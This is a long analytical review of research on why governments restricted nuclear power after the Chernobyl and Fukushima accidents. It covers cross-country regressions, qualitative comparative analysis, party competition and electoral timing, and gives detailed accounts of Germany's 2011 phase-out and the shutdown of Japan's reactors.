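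The details make it doubtful that accidents were the cause. Policies to fund research and policies to spread the use of renewable energy both increased after Fukushima and after a 1999 accident at Tokaimura in Japan, but neither increased after Chernobyl. Tokaimura is rated 4 on the international scale for nuclear accidents and Chernobyl is rated 7, the maximum, so Chernobyl should have had the larger effect. It seems more likely that governments were adopting climate policies around the time of the two later accidents anyway. Wind and solar power may have been too primitive in 1986 for governments to promote them widely, but that would not explain why research funding did not increase. The data also end only four years after Fukushima, so they cannot show directly whether its effect faded after seven years.

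Even if the effect is real, it is not evidence of restriction, because a government can subsidize wind farms and keep all its reactors. The count also gives a small research grant the same weight as a national subsidy law.

Natural disasters allow a cleaner comparison because a flood or an earthquake hits some countries and not others. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) studied 85 countries to see whether those that suffered more disasters than usual in 2007–2011 had improved their policies for reducing disaster risk by 2015. They compared each country's disasters mainly with its own 30-year average, and measured its policies using the grades from 1 to 5 that governments gave themselves on 22 goals.

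The relationship was very weak and slightly negative, whether Nohrstedt and colleagues counted disasters, deaths, people affected or economic losses. Chile and Japan, for example, both had losses several times their usual level. Chile's average grade rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest improvement, while Japan's did not change.

This is strong evidence against the view that worse disasters produce more reform. But Japan was writing much stricter rules for its reactors in these years, so its unchanged grade clearly did not reflect restrictions on technology. The governments also graded their own work. And an earthquake has no owner or manufacturer whose product a government could ban, so the politics of preparing for one may have little in common with the politics of restricting an industry.

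### When every country is hit at once

Nohrstedt and colleagues could compare countries that had suffered unusual disasters with countries that had not. Researchers who study a shared disaster have no unaffected countries to compare, since every government saw Chernobyl in the same week. If reactor construction fell everywhere after 1986, the cause could be Chernobyl or something else that happened worldwide around the same time.

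There was at least one other strong candidate explanation. In 1985 Saudi Arabia raised its oil production from 2 million to 6 million barrels a day and the price of oil collapsed, so fossil fuels became cheaper at the same time as people became more afraid of reactors.

The problem is easy to see in a typical regression equation:

*y*ᵢₜ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ₜ + *c*·*A*ₜ + *d*·*A*ₜ·*X*ᵢ + error

Here *y*ᵢₜ is the number of construction starts in country *i* in year *t*, *a*ᵢ is the country's usual level, and *b*ₜ captures everything that affected all countries in that year, such as oil prices. *A*ₜ equals 1 after the accident and 0 before it, *X*ᵢ is a feature of the country, such as large gas reserves, and *c* is the worldwide effect of the accident. No amount of data can determine *c* if *b*ₜ is in the equation, because adding 5 to *c* and subtracting 5 from *b*ₜ in every year after the accident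 gives the same predictions.

Researchers therefore have to leave out either the separate coefficients for each year or the accident indicators. Csereklyei left out the accident indicators in one model and the yearly coefficients in others. In the first model, the yearly coefficients became negative in 1986 and stayed negative, which is equally consistent with an effect of Chernobyl and an effect of cheap oil.

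The more important number for predicting which countries restrict is *d*, the extra reaction of countries with the feature *X*. The data can determine *d* because countries differ in *X*, even though they all experienced the accident. Suppose reactor construction starts fell from 10 a year to 4 in countries with a lot of gas and from 10 to 7 in the others. The estimate of *d* is then the extra fall of 3. It measures a reaction to the accident only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That is doubtful for gas, because falling fuel prices could easily have reduced reactor building more in gas-rich countries even without the Chernobyl accident.

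Even with a better comparison, reactor counts would be an imperfect measure of legal restrictions. Construction can stop for economic reasons, without any public decision to restrict it. Restrictions can also leave the counts unchanged. When Belgium passed its phase-out law, it wasn't building any reactors and its existing ones could keep running for years, so neither construction starts nor the number of operating reactors changed.

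### Evidence on the five factors

The *domestic industrial stake* has some indirect support. In Csereklyei's regressions, the coefficient on the previous year's construction starts is between 0.31 and 0.37. For a country that starts at most one large reactor a year, a start therefore raises the probability of another the next year by roughly 31 to 37 percentage points. Csereklyei interprets this as lock-in, meaning that a country with trained staff, suppliers and a suitable grid tends to keep building.

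However, a company that orders four identical reactors and starts one each year would produce the same pattern without any lobbying. The coefficient also covers all years from 1965 to 2009, so it doesn't show whether countries with a large industry were better at resisting restrictions after an accident. To test that, a researcher would have to measure jobs, exports or state investment before the accident and see whether they predict the reaction.

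The evidence on substitutes is better. Fuhrmann found that countries build nuclear plants largely to meet growing energy needs and make their supply more secure, and that countries producing less of their own energy were more likely to build. This result is also about ordinary years. The most relevant finding for the years after an accident comes from an earlier version of the Chernobyl study, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), which reported that growth in democracies slowed more where fossil fuel reserves were large.

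Either cheap replacements or lobbying by rival producers could explain this. The United States alone could account for much of the result, since it had large reserves and 90 of the 294 reactors in democracies. The main text of the 2024 draft does not repeat the finding. It focuses on lobbying, using evidence on votes and donations in the US Congress and speeches in the British Parliament.

The closest statistical evidence on *veto points* concerns how long reactors take to build. Benson compared completed reactors around the world and found that construction took about 9.5% longer, or eight months for a typical large reactor, where political decentralization was one standard deviation (a measure of how much countries typically differ from the average) higher. Construction took 22.6% longer in federal countries than in unitary ones. Freudling-Braun (2026) repeated the analysis in *Political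 Decentralization and Nuclear Power Plant Lead Times* and also found that decentralization was associated with longer construction, most consistently for the power of regional governments.

The association disappeared when Benson compared only reactors of the same model. Perhaps decentralized countries build designs that take longer for technical reasons. But most models exist in only one country or a few similar ones, so the comparison may have included too little variation between countries to detect an association. India is an exception to the association, because it is federal but has become much faster at building its own type of reactor.

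In his dissertation, *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020), Benson found that coal and hydroelectric plants also take longer to build and cost more in decentralized countries, particularly very democratic ones, so slow construction isn't specific to nuclear power or to accidents. Researchers disagree about whether accidents slow construction at all. Qian attributed the slowdown in democracies after Chernobyl to longer delays. Benson also estimated effects of accidents on building time, but he notes that Csereklyei and other researchers had found none for Three Mile Island or Chernobyl.

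Building time probably understates the effect of veto points. It is measured from the first pouring of concrete, after the licensing disputes and lawsuits that often decide whether a company builds at all, and the data exclude plants that opponents stopped permanently. Benson also did not study closures. If veto points protect the status quo, they should slow down a phase-out as well as a new plant, but the effect on phase-outs can't be seen in construction data.

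The studies of reactor numbers by Csereklyei, Fuhrmann, and Makarin and colleagues include no measure of *opposition movements*, such as the size of protests or votes for green parties. Democracy is a poor stand-in, because France and West Germany were both democracies in 1986 but had very different anti-nuclear movements. Leaving movements out could also distort other results. For example, if movements are stronger in democracies, their effect will look like an effect of democracy.

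*Electoral timing* is also missing from these studies, though it may be the easiest of the five factors to test. In countries with fixed election dates, the time between Chernobyl and the next election was close to random, so it is unlikely to depend on the size of the nuclear industry or the strength of the greens. A researcher could compare countries that had an election soon after an accident with those that did not, and the difference would be much easier to interpret than a difference between countries with and without gas.

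Even that comparison would involve few countries. Five factors, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, so a regression estimating all of them and their interactions would have more combinations than there were places with reactors in 2011.

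## Comparisons of small groups of countries

Researchers who study only six to sixteen countries can read each country's parliamentary debates, party platforms and newspapers. This lets them judge things the statistical studies leave out, such as how organized the opposition was or whether a party changed its position before or after an election. But they have even fewer cases to compare. With ten countries and five yes-or-no factors, at least 22 of the 32 possible combinations have no example.

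### How qualitative comparative analysis works

The sociologist Charles Ragin introduced qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) in 1987 for small samples. The researcher codes each case as having or lacking a few conditions and looks for combinations that always accompany the outcome. A condition is necessary if the outcome never happens without it, and sufficient if the outcome always happens with it. Several combinations can be sufficient for the same outcome, so Italy and Germany may have given up nuclear power for different reasons.

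*Nuclear disasters as critical junctures* (Cornelisse, 2023), a master's thesis at Leiden University, applied the method to ten Western European countries. The table below uses three of the thesis's five conditions and only the responses to Fukushima. A country's nuclear debate is adversarial if rival coalitions had room to compete over policy, and unitary if one coalition dominated. A national or relevant regional election counts if it came within 60 weeks of the disaster. Media amplification means roughly that coverage was unusually heavy or alarming, mostly quoted opponents of nuclear power, or turned into a debate about the country's own reactors. The outcome is a decision to phase out nuclear power or build no new plants.

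| Adversarial debate | Election within 60 weeks | Media amplification | Countries | Major policy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Germany, Switzerland | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Italy | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Finland, Spain | No |
| No | Yes | No | France | No |
| No | No | Yes | Belgium | No |
| No | No | No | Netherlands, Sweden, United Kingdom | No |
| Yes | No | No | None | Unknown |
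| No | Yes | Yes | None | Unknown |

Germany, Switzerland and Italy all had an adversarial debate and media amplification, and all three changed policy. Germany and Switzerland also had an election but Italy did not, so the election made no difference, and the two combinations reduce to an adversarial debate with media amplification. No other country had both. Among these ten countries, then, this combination was necessary and sufficient for a major change.

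The last two rows have no countries, so the researcher has to leave their outcomes open or guess them. QCA software often fills in whichever outcomes make the final rule shortest. If it fills in a policy change for the row with an adversarial debate, no election and quiet media, the rule becomes "A, together with either M or e".

Recoding a single country can change the result even more. Cornelisse counts Belgium as unchanged, while the NEA lists it among the countries that strengthened their phase-out plans. If Belgium's outcome is recoded as "yes", all four countries with media amplification changed policy and the other six did not. The rule then needs only media amplification (M), not the type of debate.

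### Twenty responses to three accidents

The full thesis has twenty cases because Cornelisse also coded each country's response to an earlier accident, which was Three Mile Island for France and Sweden and Chernobyl for the others. Six of the twenty cases were major changes: Sweden after Three Mile Island, Italy and Switzerland after Chernobyl, and Germany, Italy and Switzerland after Fukushima. The table below shows how often change occurred with and without each of the five conditions.

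| Condition | Changed policy when present | Changed policy when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debate | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Media amplification | 5 of 9 | 1 of 11 |
| Election within 60 weeks | 4 of 12 | 2 of 8 |
| Below-average nuclear share of electricity | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Below-average dependence on energy imports | 2 of 9 | 4 of 11 |

Countries that relied heavily on nuclear power changed policy exactly as often as those that did not. Countries that imported a lot of their energy changed policy slightly more often than the rest, although Cornelisse had expected them to keep their reactors. Elections made little difference.

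Adversarial debate stands out because all six changes occurred in the ten cases that had it. If the changes had been distributed at random among the twenty cases, this would happen only about once in 185 tries. The coding is therefore a bigger concern than chance. Cornelisse decided which debates were adversarial partly by comparing what happened after each accident with a published list of typical responses to a crisis, so her knowledge of the outcome could easily have influenced the codes. She classified West Germany in 1986 as unitary because the large parties had not yet adopted the movement's views. Someone who knew only about the 80,000 demonstrators at Wackersdorf might have classified it differently.

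She also merged two types of debate. The theory she used, the advocacy coalition framework, has a third type in which coalitions collaborate, and her appendix assigns five of the ten "adversarial" cases to that type, including Italy in 1986 and Germany in 2011. So even by her own coding, open conflict wasn't necessary for policy change. In all six cases of change, no single coalition had dominated nuclear policy beforehand.

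In her final formula, an adversarial debate led to change either when no election was upcoming or when there was media amplification in a country with a low nuclear share or low energy imports. Both parts are fragile. The first rests on Switzerland in 1986 and Italy in 2011, and coding these cases as free of electoral pressure is rather misleading because voters in both countries had another way to decide the matter. Italians voted in a referendum three months after Fukushima, and Swiss opponents could threaten to call one. The second needs the energy conditions only because of Finland after Chernobyl, which had an adversarial debate and media amplification but did not change course.

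The twenty cases cover 15 of the 32 possible combinations, and they come from ten countries, each counted once after Chernobyl and once after Fukushima. Cornelisse acknowledges that a country's response to Fukushima depended partly on what it had done after Chernobyl. The thesis is most useful because it publishes all its codes, so others can dispute them. Its only solid result is that no accident led to a major policy change in the ten cases where a single pro-nuclear coalition dominated.

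### Movements, allies and party competition

A more detailed study of the same accident, *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies* (Bernardi, Morales and colleagues, 2018), also emphasizes political conflict. It compared 12 established democracies from March 2011 to March 2013, using newswires from national news agencies, public surveys, databases of legislation and parliamentary activity, and newspaper editorials. Cornelisse took her 2011 media coverage codes from this study because it measured the balance of pro- and anti-nuclear opinion in the same way for every country.

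Bernardi and colleagues arrived at two hypotheses. The first is that an accident is more likely to change policy when opponents mobilize intensely, the public agrees with them, and they have major political allies. The second is that opponents are more likely to mobilize intensely when they can attach their demands to an existing debate and draw on existing organizations.

If three conditions must hold at once, it is less surprising that so few countries restricted nuclear power after Fukushima. The hypotheses also explain how a large movement can fail, since it may have public support but no major party behind it. Spain and Finland may be examples. Cornelisse, citing research on Western European parties, writes that both governments supported nuclear power while most of the public opposed it.

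However, Bernardi and colleagues set out to develop a theory, and they present these as hypotheses for future research. Because the hypotheses were drawn from the 12 countries, those countries can't serve as an independent test of them. The contrast between West German and Dutch protest after Chernobyl gives the second hypothesis some support.

*The Politics of Nuclear Energy in Western Europe* (2017), a book edited by Müller and Thurner, has the longest time span of these comparisons, covering 16 countries over more than 60 years. In its *Conclusion*, Müller, Thurner and Schulze draw on seven detailed country studies, shorter accounts of the other countries and a quantitative analysis. They sort the countries into four groups according to how their policies reversed.

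They found that nuclear power had become one of the issues over which mainstream parties compete, and that these parties were remarkably willing to change position when government office was at stake. They reject two common accounts of nuclear policy, that experts decide it on technical grounds and that it results from a fight between the established parties and business on one side and the anti-nuclear movement, green parties and critical citizens on the other.

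Cornelisse describes two ways this happened. An election could bring a different coalition to power, or a large party could change its position because it feared losing votes to a small anti-nuclear party. In the second case, a green party can influence policy without joining a government. The finding is therefore compatible with green parties mattering a great deal, as long as a larger party fears losing votes to them.

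Public opinion had a similarly limited role. *Comparative Phasing-Out Nuclear Energy*, a summary by the Mannheim research center MZES of the project behind the book, calls public opinion an important driver but finds that politicians made the critical decisions with a great deal of autonomy.

Party competition explains how reversals happen better than it predicts where they will happen. Parties compete for office in Sweden and Britain, which did not reverse their policies, as well as in Germany and Switzerland, which did. To predict the next reversal, a researcher would need to know before the accident which large party could gain or keep office by changing its position on nuclear power. That is much harder to measure than the date of an election.

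### Elections in two comparisons by the same author

*Policy Change or Policy Intractability in Post-Crisis Landscape* (Chien, 2013) provides the best support for electoral timing as a predictor. It compares three places that reversed policy after Fukushima (Switzerland, Taiwan and Italy) with three that did not (the United States, France and India), mostly using news reports and officials' public statements. Neither the nuclear share nor past experience of accidents separated the two groups. Switzerland depended heavily on reactors and reversed, while India depended on them much less and kept building. The United States, Switzerland and Italy had all experienced an accident at home or fallout from Chernobyl, but only Switzerland and Italy reversed.

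The two groups did differ in electoral pressure. The three countries that reversed were either in the middle of an election campaign or had an unpopular leader, and Chien found no such pressure in the other three. The Swiss Green Liberals, who opposed nuclear power, went from 3 seats to 12 in the federal election that October.

Either an approaching election or an unpopular leader can meet the condition of electoral pressure. The second alternative is there to cover Italy, which had no major national election at the time. Silvio Berlusconi's government was unpopular, with only 28% of Italians in a 2010 poll wanting it to complete its term. But a researcher who can choose between the two alternatives after seeing the outcome will find electoral pressure in a great many countries.

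Researchers also disagree about how soon after an accident an election must come to count as electoral pressure. Chien counts Taiwan's presidential election, held ten months after the Fukushima accident, but not France's, held about thirteen months after it. Cornelisse counts the French election because her limit is 60 weeks, which she chose to include the British election of 1987. That election came 59 weeks after Chernobyl, and other researchers had linked it to the nuclear issue. The French winner had also pledged to cut nuclear power, so it is hard to argue that the campaign was too distant from the accident to matter.

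*Crisis and Essence of Choice* (Chien 2014), a later study, covers Germany, France, Spain, Sweden, Italy and Switzerland. It identifies elections, past experience and the institutional setting as the three variables that shape how much attention policymakers give to a distant accident. Even if each variable had only two values, there would be eight possible combinations, and six countries cannot cover them all.

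Elections held very soon after an accident may work against restriction. Cornelisse's data include three national elections within eight weeks of an accident, in the Netherlands and Spain in 1986 and in Finland in 2011. None of these countries made a major change. She suggests that there may have been too little time for nuclear power to become an election issue, or that other issues mattered more. A government with only a few weeks left can also promise a review, as the Dutch government did, and let its successor decide. Three cases can't establish this, but they are a reason not to assume that earlier elections always increase pressure.

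### The case that accidents only speed up existing policy

All these studies look for something that made countries respond differently to the accident. The main rival explanation is that the accident changed little and most countries continued in the direction they were already going. In a draft conference paper, *The Global Political Aftershocks of the Fukushima-Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, Bratt (2012) argues that Fukushima accentuated existing political and economic conditions. The reasons for building reactors were still demand for electricity, energy security and climate change, and the reasons against were still safety, cost and the link to nuclear weapons. Five years later, the NEA similarly concluded that countries committed to nuclear power generally stayed committed, and those with phase-out plans accelerated them.

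There is a good deal of evidence that national nuclear policies after Fukushima largely followed earlier trends. Even before the accident, the NEA's long-term projections showed no growth in German or Belgian nuclear capacity. Its projections for China did not change between 2009 and 2014, despite the pause in approvals. Uekoetter (2012) points out that the German nuclear industry had been in decline for more than three decades. McCauley, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Energy Justice and Policy Change*, treat Chernobyl rather than Fukushima as the critical moment for the German phase-out and attribute it largely to the rise of small energy companies.

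Canadian provinces responded differently to the accident. Ontario held 17 days of public hearings on two new reactors in the weeks that followed, although environmental groups wanted the hearings postponed. A federal panel approved the project that August. Only Quebec became more cautious about nuclear power, delaying the refurbishment of its Gentilly-2 reactor. Support for nuclear power there had been around 20% for almost a decade, and the province had abundant hydroelectricity. Bratt cites this as an example of the accident reinforcing an existing tendency. It is also consistent with the idea that a cheap substitute makes restriction easier.

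A country's earlier policy predicts most outcomes correctly, but mainly because most countries did nothing. Of the 29 countries and territories with reactors outside Japan, only Belgium, Germany, Switzerland and Taiwan restricted them within two years, so a prediction that none would do so is wrong four times. Predicting that every country would follow the law in force on the day before the accident gets Belgium right but still misses the other three. Predicting a return to any earlier phase-out commitment also gets Germany right, but gets Sweden wrong. Both predictions based on earlier policy therefore make three errors, only one fewer than predicting that no country would act.

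*Climate policies after Fukushima* (Skea, Lechtenböhmer and Asuka, 2013) compares Britain, Germany and Japan, which had all planned to rely on nuclear power before the accident. Germany and Japan changed their plans afterwards, but Britain did not.

Earlier policy is also partly a result of the five factors. Germany passed its 2002 phase-out law because the Greens, then the junior coalition partner, had made a phase-out a condition of staying in the government. If that law made it easier for a conservative government to close reactors in 2011, the anti-nuclear movement affected the decision through the law. A researcher who attributed everything possible to earlier policy before looking for an effect of the movement would underestimate the movement's effect.

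One accident can also lead a country to adopt a policy that a later accident speeds up. Bratt himself contrasts Fukushima with Chernobyl, which he thinks transformed the international nuclear industry. The claim that accidents rarely redirect policy is more convincing for the first two years after an accident than for the following twenty-five.

### Which countries changed direction

After Fukushima, Switzerland, Taiwan and Italy clearly changed direction, abandoning their plans for new reactors or at least putting them in serious doubt. Germany changed direction from its 2010 policy but not from its 2002 policy. Belgium mostly kept its existing law, and Japan was the site of the accident, so neither case helps much to explain why a distant disaster redirects policy.

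Dependence on nuclear power does not predict which countries turned away from it after the accident, and the number of reactors does so only weakly. Bratt counted an average of 14.2 working reactors in the five countries he classed as phasing out and 11.9 in thirty others. This difference of about two reactors means little because the countries within each group vary so much. Japan had most of the reactors in the first group, while Germany, Belgium, Switzerland and Italy had 29 in total before the accident, or about 7 each on average. Without the United States, the average for the second group falls to just under 9.

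Reactor exports may be a better measure of a country's industrial stake in nuclear power. France, Russia and South Korea were all exporting nuclear technology in 2011, and none of them restricted it within two years. Germany, Italy and Taiwan, the three places that clearly turned against nuclear power, were not comparable exporters. Taiwan relied on foreign technology, and Italy intended to build French-designed reactors. Germany had sold reactors to Brazil and Argentina in the 1970s, but its industry was much weaker by 2011. Finland exported no reactors either but kept building them, so lacking an export industry removes an obstacle to restriction but is not enough to cause it.

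These countries provide weak evidence on whether having substitutes matters, because import dependence is a poor measure of a country's alternatives to nuclear power. Taiwan imports over 97% of its energy but still turned against nuclear power, while South Korea cited its lack of alternatives as a reason to continue with it.

All three places that turned against nuclear power had organized opposition, as did Germany. But so did Finland and Spain, which did not turn against it, and India, where protesters delayed a plant at Kudankulam. Organized opposition therefore looks nearly necessary for such a turn but far from sufficient, as Bernardi and colleagues' first hypothesis would predict.

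The number of veto points does not predict policy well, since Switzerland has many and turned against nuclear power, while Britain has few and did not. Citizens' power to force a national vote stands out more in Cornelisse's data. Of her ten countries, only Switzerland and Italy had it, and both changed policy after both accidents. The other eight countries made major changes in only two of sixteen cases, one of them in Sweden, where the government called a referendum itself. A popular vote gives opponents a way around a parliament that supports nuclear power, and even the threat of one can make a government give way. However, this pattern rests on two countries and emerged only after the results were known.

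Switzerland and Sweden relied equally on reactors and had similar plans to replace them, but only Switzerland abandoned its plans. The Swiss government faced a federal election seven months after the accident, opponents who could force a referendum, and an adversarial debate. Sweden's next national election was more than three years away, its citizens could not force a vote, and Cornelisse classified its debate as unitary. Any of these three differences could explain the different outcomes, and comparing the two countries cannot show which one does.

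## How Germany, Japan, Italy and Sweden decided

Several explanations often fit a country's decision equally well, as they did for Switzerland and Sweden. Putting the events in order can rule some of them out, because a cause has to come before its effect. For example, a government that changed its policy two weeks before an election can't have been reacting to the result, though it may have feared it.

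### Germany's reversal, step by step

The German anti-nuclear movement was already decades old in 2011. The Greens entered parliament in 1983, and the Social Democrats turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl. The two parties formed their first federal coalition in 1998, agreed on a phase-out with the power companies in 2000 and put it into law in 2002. Only two commercial reactors closed between then and 2010, and Skea and colleagues attribute only one of those closures to the phase-out.

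In 2009 Chancellor Angela Merkel formed a coalition of her Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party and the Free Democrats (FDP). In October 2010 the coalition passed a law extending the lifetimes of Germany's 17 nuclear reactors. Under the old law the reactors had a combined 67 years of operation left, and the extension added 196. In a poll for the environment ministry, 63% of people opposed longer lifetimes and 25% supported them.

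In 2010 Germany already had a strong movement, a successful green party, a growing renewables industry and a public that opposed the extension, yet the government passed it anyway. These factors may have been necessary for the reversal five months later, but they weren't enough to cause it.

The table below lists the main events of 2011. Most of the dates come from *Behavioral and Institutionalist Perspectives on Preference Formation in a Contested Political Context* (Rinscheid, 2019) and *The Shelf life of a Socio-Technical Disaster* (Hoffman and Durlak, 2016).

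| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March | Earthquake and tsunami in Japan |
| 12 March | About 60,000 people form a 45-kilometer human chain between the Neckarwestheim nuclear plant and Stuttgart, a protest planned before the accident |
| 14 March | Merkel suspends the lifetime extension for three months |
| 15 March | The government orders the seven oldest reactors to shut; an eighth is already offline |
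| 22 March | Merkel announces an ethics commission on energy supply |
| 27 March | The CDU loses power in the state of Baden-Württemberg |
| 17 May | The Reactor Safety Commission publishes its review |
| 30 May | The government announces a phase-out by 2022 |
| 30 June | The Bundestag, the lower house, passes the phase-out by 513 votes to 79 |
| 8 July | The Bundesrat, which represents the states, lets the law pass |

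Merkel first told reporters that German plants were safe and did not face such earthquakes or waves. Within days she argued that if such a disaster could happen in a country as advanced as Japan, Germany could not simply continue as before.

New safety findings can't explain Germany's change of policy. The Reactor Safety Commission published its review two months after the moratorium, judging German plants much safer than Japanese ones and recommending no major change of policy. Hoffman and Durlak found the review much like American and French safety reports. If engineers had made the decision, the three countries would likely have made similar choices.

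The ethics commission also came too late to cause the moratorium. Its members, led by former environment minister Klaus Töpfer, considered whether the risk of nuclear power was acceptable at all. They concluded that Germany had safer ways to produce electricity and should give up nuclear power within a decade. They wrote that Fukushima had changed people's perception of the risk, not the risk itself. Supporters of nuclear power complained that Merkel had set up the commission to justify a decision she had already made. The dates partly support this complaint, but the commission may have helped make a temporary shutdown permanent. Rinscheid argues that referring the question to the commission weakened the coalition's remaining defenders of nuclear power.

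### Votes or beliefs?

Merkel announced the moratorium thirteen days before the election in Baden-Württemberg, which the CDU had governed for 58 years. The state's premier, Stefan Mappus, had strongly supported longer reactor lifetimes. His party was also in trouble over Stuttgart 21, an unpopular project to rebuild Stuttgart's main railway station. Schneider (2025), in *Germany's Energy and Climate Policy as an Ecology of Games*, argues that competition for votes explains the phase-out better than learning from the accident does. Nuclear power was the Greens' best issue, and Merkel could take it from them by adopting their position. Her memoirs mention both the coming state elections and the human chain.

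This explanation fits the timing of the moratorium better than that of the law. If Merkel had only wanted to save Baden-Württemberg, she could have let the reactors restart after the CDU lost there. Instead, her coalition closed them permanently three months later. According to Skea and colleagues, CDU leaders also feared that supporting nuclear power would rule out a future coalition with the Greens. That fear may help explain the closure, because it gave them a reason to change position whatever the date of the next election.

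A nearby election is also weak evidence in Germany, because almost any government decision comes shortly before some state election, including many decisions that have nothing to do with it. The sixteen states elect their parliaments every four or five years, so three or four vote in an average year, and seven voted in 2011. Merkel's coalition passed the unpopular extension only five months before the Baden-Württemberg election, so the approaching vote apparently did little to restrain the government until the accident made nuclear power a major issue. Meyer and Schoen (2015) expected the reversal to prevent a loss of votes rather than to win new ones.

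The main alternative explanation is that politicians really changed their minds. Rinscheid and three co-authors coded 1,956 statements about nuclear power from 558 articles in three newspapers, one each from Germany, Japan and Canada. They used discourse network analysis, which links people and organizations that make the same claims, so coalitions appear as clusters. Before the accident, the German network had two opposing camps, while nearly everyone in the Japanese network was in a single pro-nuclear camp.

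The researchers then looked at who was best connected in each network just after the accident. In Germany, all ten of the best-connected supporters of the extension said within four weeks that Fukushima had changed the conditions for nuclear power. They included leading members of the FDP and several state premiers. In Japan, only one of the ten best-connected people, Prime Minister Naoto Kan, said so in almost six months.

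This is good evidence that even the most reluctant members of the German coalition gave way, as Tsebelis's theory requires for such a large policy change, but weaker evidence that they changed their beliefs. The heads of RWE and E.ON, two companies that operated German reactors, also acknowledged that Fukushima had changed things, but they kept defending nuclear power. When some nuclear executives in Canada said the same, they meant only that their industry would have to meet higher safety standards.

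Schneider, one of Rinscheid's co-authors, now doubts that the leading politicians learned much from the disaster. He cites Markus Söder, then Bavaria's environment minister and an early supporter of the moratorium, who changed his position several times before later elections and now supports nuclear power again. These changes do make Söder look opportunistic, but he returned to supporting nuclear power after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had caused an energy crisis, and a politician who learned from the disaster could also have learned from that crisis.

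Schneider also surveyed organizations involved in German climate and energy policy between August 2011 and October 2012. Of the 48 that gave usable answers, 36 were in a camp that favored moving from nuclear and fossil energy to renewables. Together, these 36 had more than three-quarters of the influence, judged by which organizations the others considered influential. The skeptics were mostly businesses and trade associations with few links to one another, which may be why they resisted so little. The survey is a poor guide to how strong the opponents were in March 2011, because it began after the phase-out had become law, when there was little point in opposing it, and because the FDP did not take part.

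### The German renewables industry

Hoffman and Durlak attribute much of Germany's decision to companies that were ready to replace nuclear power. The share of German electricity from renewable sources rose from 10% in 2005 to 20% in 2011. Fewer Germans already expected nuclear power to be a major source of energy in thirty years' time, down from 60% in 1991 to 26% by 2004.

Germany turned out to have enough alternatives to the eight reactors it closed. The closures cut nuclear output by about 32 terawatt-hours in 2011, according to Skea and colleagues. Growth in renewables made up about 60% of this and lower net exports made up the rest, so the country burned no more fossil fuel for electricity than the year before. A government that expected this could close the reactors at a bearable cost. Substitutes can also matter through lobbying by rival producers, but there is less evidence for this.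 Hoffman and Durlak describe an industry eager to expand, but they don't show that any company persuaded the government to act in March 2011.

They also credit Germany's cultural and political ties with Japan, which go back to the nineteenth century and supposedly made the accident feel closer to Germans. Skea and colleagues mention a similar argument and set it aside. The argument is hard to test, and the close military and economic ties between the United States and Japan had no such effect on American policy.

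### How Japan's reactors closed without a law

In June 2010 the Japanese government planned to build 14 more reactors by 2030 (Duffield 2015, *Japanese Energy Policy after Fukushima Daiichi*). Less than two years later, every reactor in the country had stopped, although parliament had not passed a law to close any of them.

About a third of Japan's 54 reactors were already offline for inspection or repairs when the earthquake struck, and ten more shut down that day. In May 2011 the government asked a power company to stop two others because of the danger from earthquakes. The rest closed one by one, because a Japanese reactor has to stop for inspection after 13 months of operation. The government would not let any reactor restart without the support of local leaders, many of whom refused. Under these rules, all the reactors were bound to stop within little more than a year, and the last one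 shut down in May 2012.

National politicians could not agree on a policy. In July 2011 Kan called for a society that could eventually manage without nuclear power. His economy and industry minister, Banri Kaieda, wanted nuclear power to remain a major part of the energy supply. Kan had already lost the support of much of his party and resigned that summer, after getting parliament to pass generous subsidies for renewable energy. His successor, Yoshihiko Noda, wanted to restart reactors that passed new safety tests and give up nuclear power only in the long run.

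In 2012 Noda's government asked the public whether nuclear power should supply 0%, 15% or 20–25% of electricity by 2030. It reportedly expected people to choose 15%. In a government poll described in Cosman's *Saikado hantai*, 47% preferred to scrap nuclear power entirely, 15% chose the middle option and 13% the highest. Protests outside the prime minister's office grew to 100,000 people or more. The government also invited a random sample of citizens to discuss the question over a weekend, and Skea and colleagues report that support for the zero option rose as the participants learned more.

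On 14 September 2012 a Japanese government council announced a strategy of building no new reactors, closing existing ones after 40 years and aiming for zero nuclear power in the 2030s. The country's largest business associations lobbied against it, and the cabinet never formally adopted the full strategy, so the plan was already weak when the pro-nuclear Liberal Democratic Party won the election that December.

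Most Japanese voters opposed nuclear power but still returned the Liberal Democrats to office in later elections. Aldrich, in *Anti-Nuclear Sentiment and Japan's Energy Choices*, thinks they cared more about other issues, especially the economy. He also blames uncritical media, pressure from business and the lack of sustained political opposition. The Liberal Democrats' coalition partner, Komeito, had promised to seek an end to nuclear power but largely stopped talking about it once in office, and lost little support.

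### Why winning the election did not reopen the reactors

From December 2012, Japan's national government wanted the country's reactors running, and parliament broadly agreed. Yet Sendai 1, the first reactor to restart under the new safety rules, did so only in August 2015, as Takao notes. The reactors stayed closed because the default had changed. Before the accident, a reactor normally restarted after passing its routine inspection. Afterwards, it stayed closed unless the local authorities and, from 2013, a new and stricter regulator approved, and residents could still go to court to stop it.

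Local leaders in Japan had no general legal power to forbid a reactor restart, but national governments respected their objections, as they had before the accident. The governor of Niigata, whose prefecture has the country's largest nuclear plant, refused to approve restarts even after the government introduced safety tests to reassure people. In July 2012 local authorities reluctantly agreed, under strong pressure from Tokyo, to let two reactors restart at Ohi. Those two had to stop for inspection in September 2013, leaving Japan with no working reactors for almost two years.

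Ohi supplies the Kansai region around Osaka, which had got half its electricity from nuclear power, far above the national average. Other regions could send little power because, as Duffield explains, eastern and western Japan use different electrical frequencies, and only about one reactor's output could pass between them. So the first restart came where nuclear power was especially hard to replace. Elsewhere Japan coped by burning more imported gas and using less electricity. Consumption in the Tokyo area fell by 16% in the summer of 2011.

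Courts could keep a reactor closed even when the regulator and local leaders had agreed to open it. In April 2015 a court in Fukui prefecture barred the restart of two reactors at Takahama because it considered the new safety rules inadequate. The court later lifted the order, but in March 2016 a court in Otsu, in the neighboring prefecture of Shiga, shut the same reactors down again. A month later the Fukuoka High Court rejected a similar case against the Sendai plant. Aldrich describes the rulings as mixed, but a single ruling against the operator was enough to stop a reactor.

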